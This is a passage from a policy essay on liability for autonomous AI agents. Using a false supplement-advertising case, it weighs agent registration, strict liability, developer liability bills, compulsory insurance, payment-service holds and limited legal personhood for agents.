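Some people in government think existing law is mostly sufficient. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI agents rather than a complete overhaul, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The supplement case supports Herbosch, since ordinary consumer law already covers most of it. The more ambitious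 proposals would mainly help when the operator was careful, can't be traced or has died.

A register would connect each agent to a person or company. Srinivasan argues for mandatory systems that make agents traceable before serious harm forces courts to improvise. If platforms refused to pay unregistered agents, a victim would know whom to sue. But a dishonest operator could claim that a person writes the posts, and platforms can't reliably tell the difference. Registration would also burden hobbyists and expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as critics of a government. Requiring registration only when an account applies for payment would reduce both the burden and the exposure, because the platform already collects identity documents at that point.

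Strict liability would make an owner pay for harm even after taking reasonable care. This would help the viewer who had a seizure despite the careful owner's checks. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that owners would respond by controlling their agents tightly, which would limit what the agents could do. Tighter control is a good result for an account that gives health advice. The objection is more serious for low-risk accounts, whose owners might have to pay for mistakes that nobody could have prevented.

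Strict liability also does little about operators who are hard to find. If an operator gains $16,000 from false advertising and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $160,000 to make the scheme unprofitable on average:

$16,000 ÷ 0.10 = $160,000

Few small operators could pay that much. If better tracing raised the chance to one in two, the necessary penalty would fall to $32,000.

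Congress is considering liability for developers, who are easier to find and usually have more money. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc says developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), but it wouldn't help in the supplement case, which involved no hacking.

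A developer can train a model not to invent nurses, so holding developers liable could prevent some of the harm. But the owner, unlike the developer, can see the affiliate agreement and check the capsules. Making the developer pay for all the harm would raise prices for honest users and give the owner less reason to supervise the agent. Shared liability would be fairer if the model made the deception unusually easy.

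Compulsory insurance would help victims whose operator has no money. Insurers could also require safeguards, such as a ban on medical claims. But the premiums might force many small accounts to close. An account that makes $66 a month, like the cheaper video account at 500,000 counted views, would lose about three-quarters of its profit to a hypothetical $50 premium. Insurers also tend to exclude deliberate fraud, so some of the worst cases would not be covered. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could instead deposit cryptocurrency as collateral, but if buyers had lost $80,000 between them, a $1,000 deposit would repay very little of it.

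Duties on payment services look more promising for accounts that earn ordinary money. A service could hold an affiliate's first commissions for 60 days, verify the payee, and freeze the balance after a credible complaint. In the supplement case, these steps might keep the $16,000 available for refunds. They could also harm honest people, since competitors can file false complaints and verification can fail for trivial reasons, as Bernth found on YouTube. Any freeze would need a short time limit and a person who can lift it. The rule would not cover crypto tips sent straight to an agent's wallet.

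The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person for limited purposes. Qu and colleagues suggest that a self-sovereign agent could be sued, fined, and required to carry insurance or post a bond, without gaining human-like rights. They argue that courts may need a stable target that holds assets. Companies are legal persons for similar reasons.

Qu and colleagues also recognise that people could use the agent to avoid liability. An operator could leave $500 in the agent's wallet, take the $16,000 for himself and tell the victims to sue the agent. They would therefore also hold liable the people who enable or benefit from an agent, and let courts freeze or seize its funds. With those safeguards, personhood adds little as long as there is an operator to sue. It could help if the operator has died and no heir has taken over, but courts may be able to seize the money without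 it. Admiralty courts already let claimants arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. A crypto wallet is harder to seize than a ship because the court needs the private key. If a program generated that key inside a sealed chip, as TEE_HEE's did, nobody may be able to hand it over.
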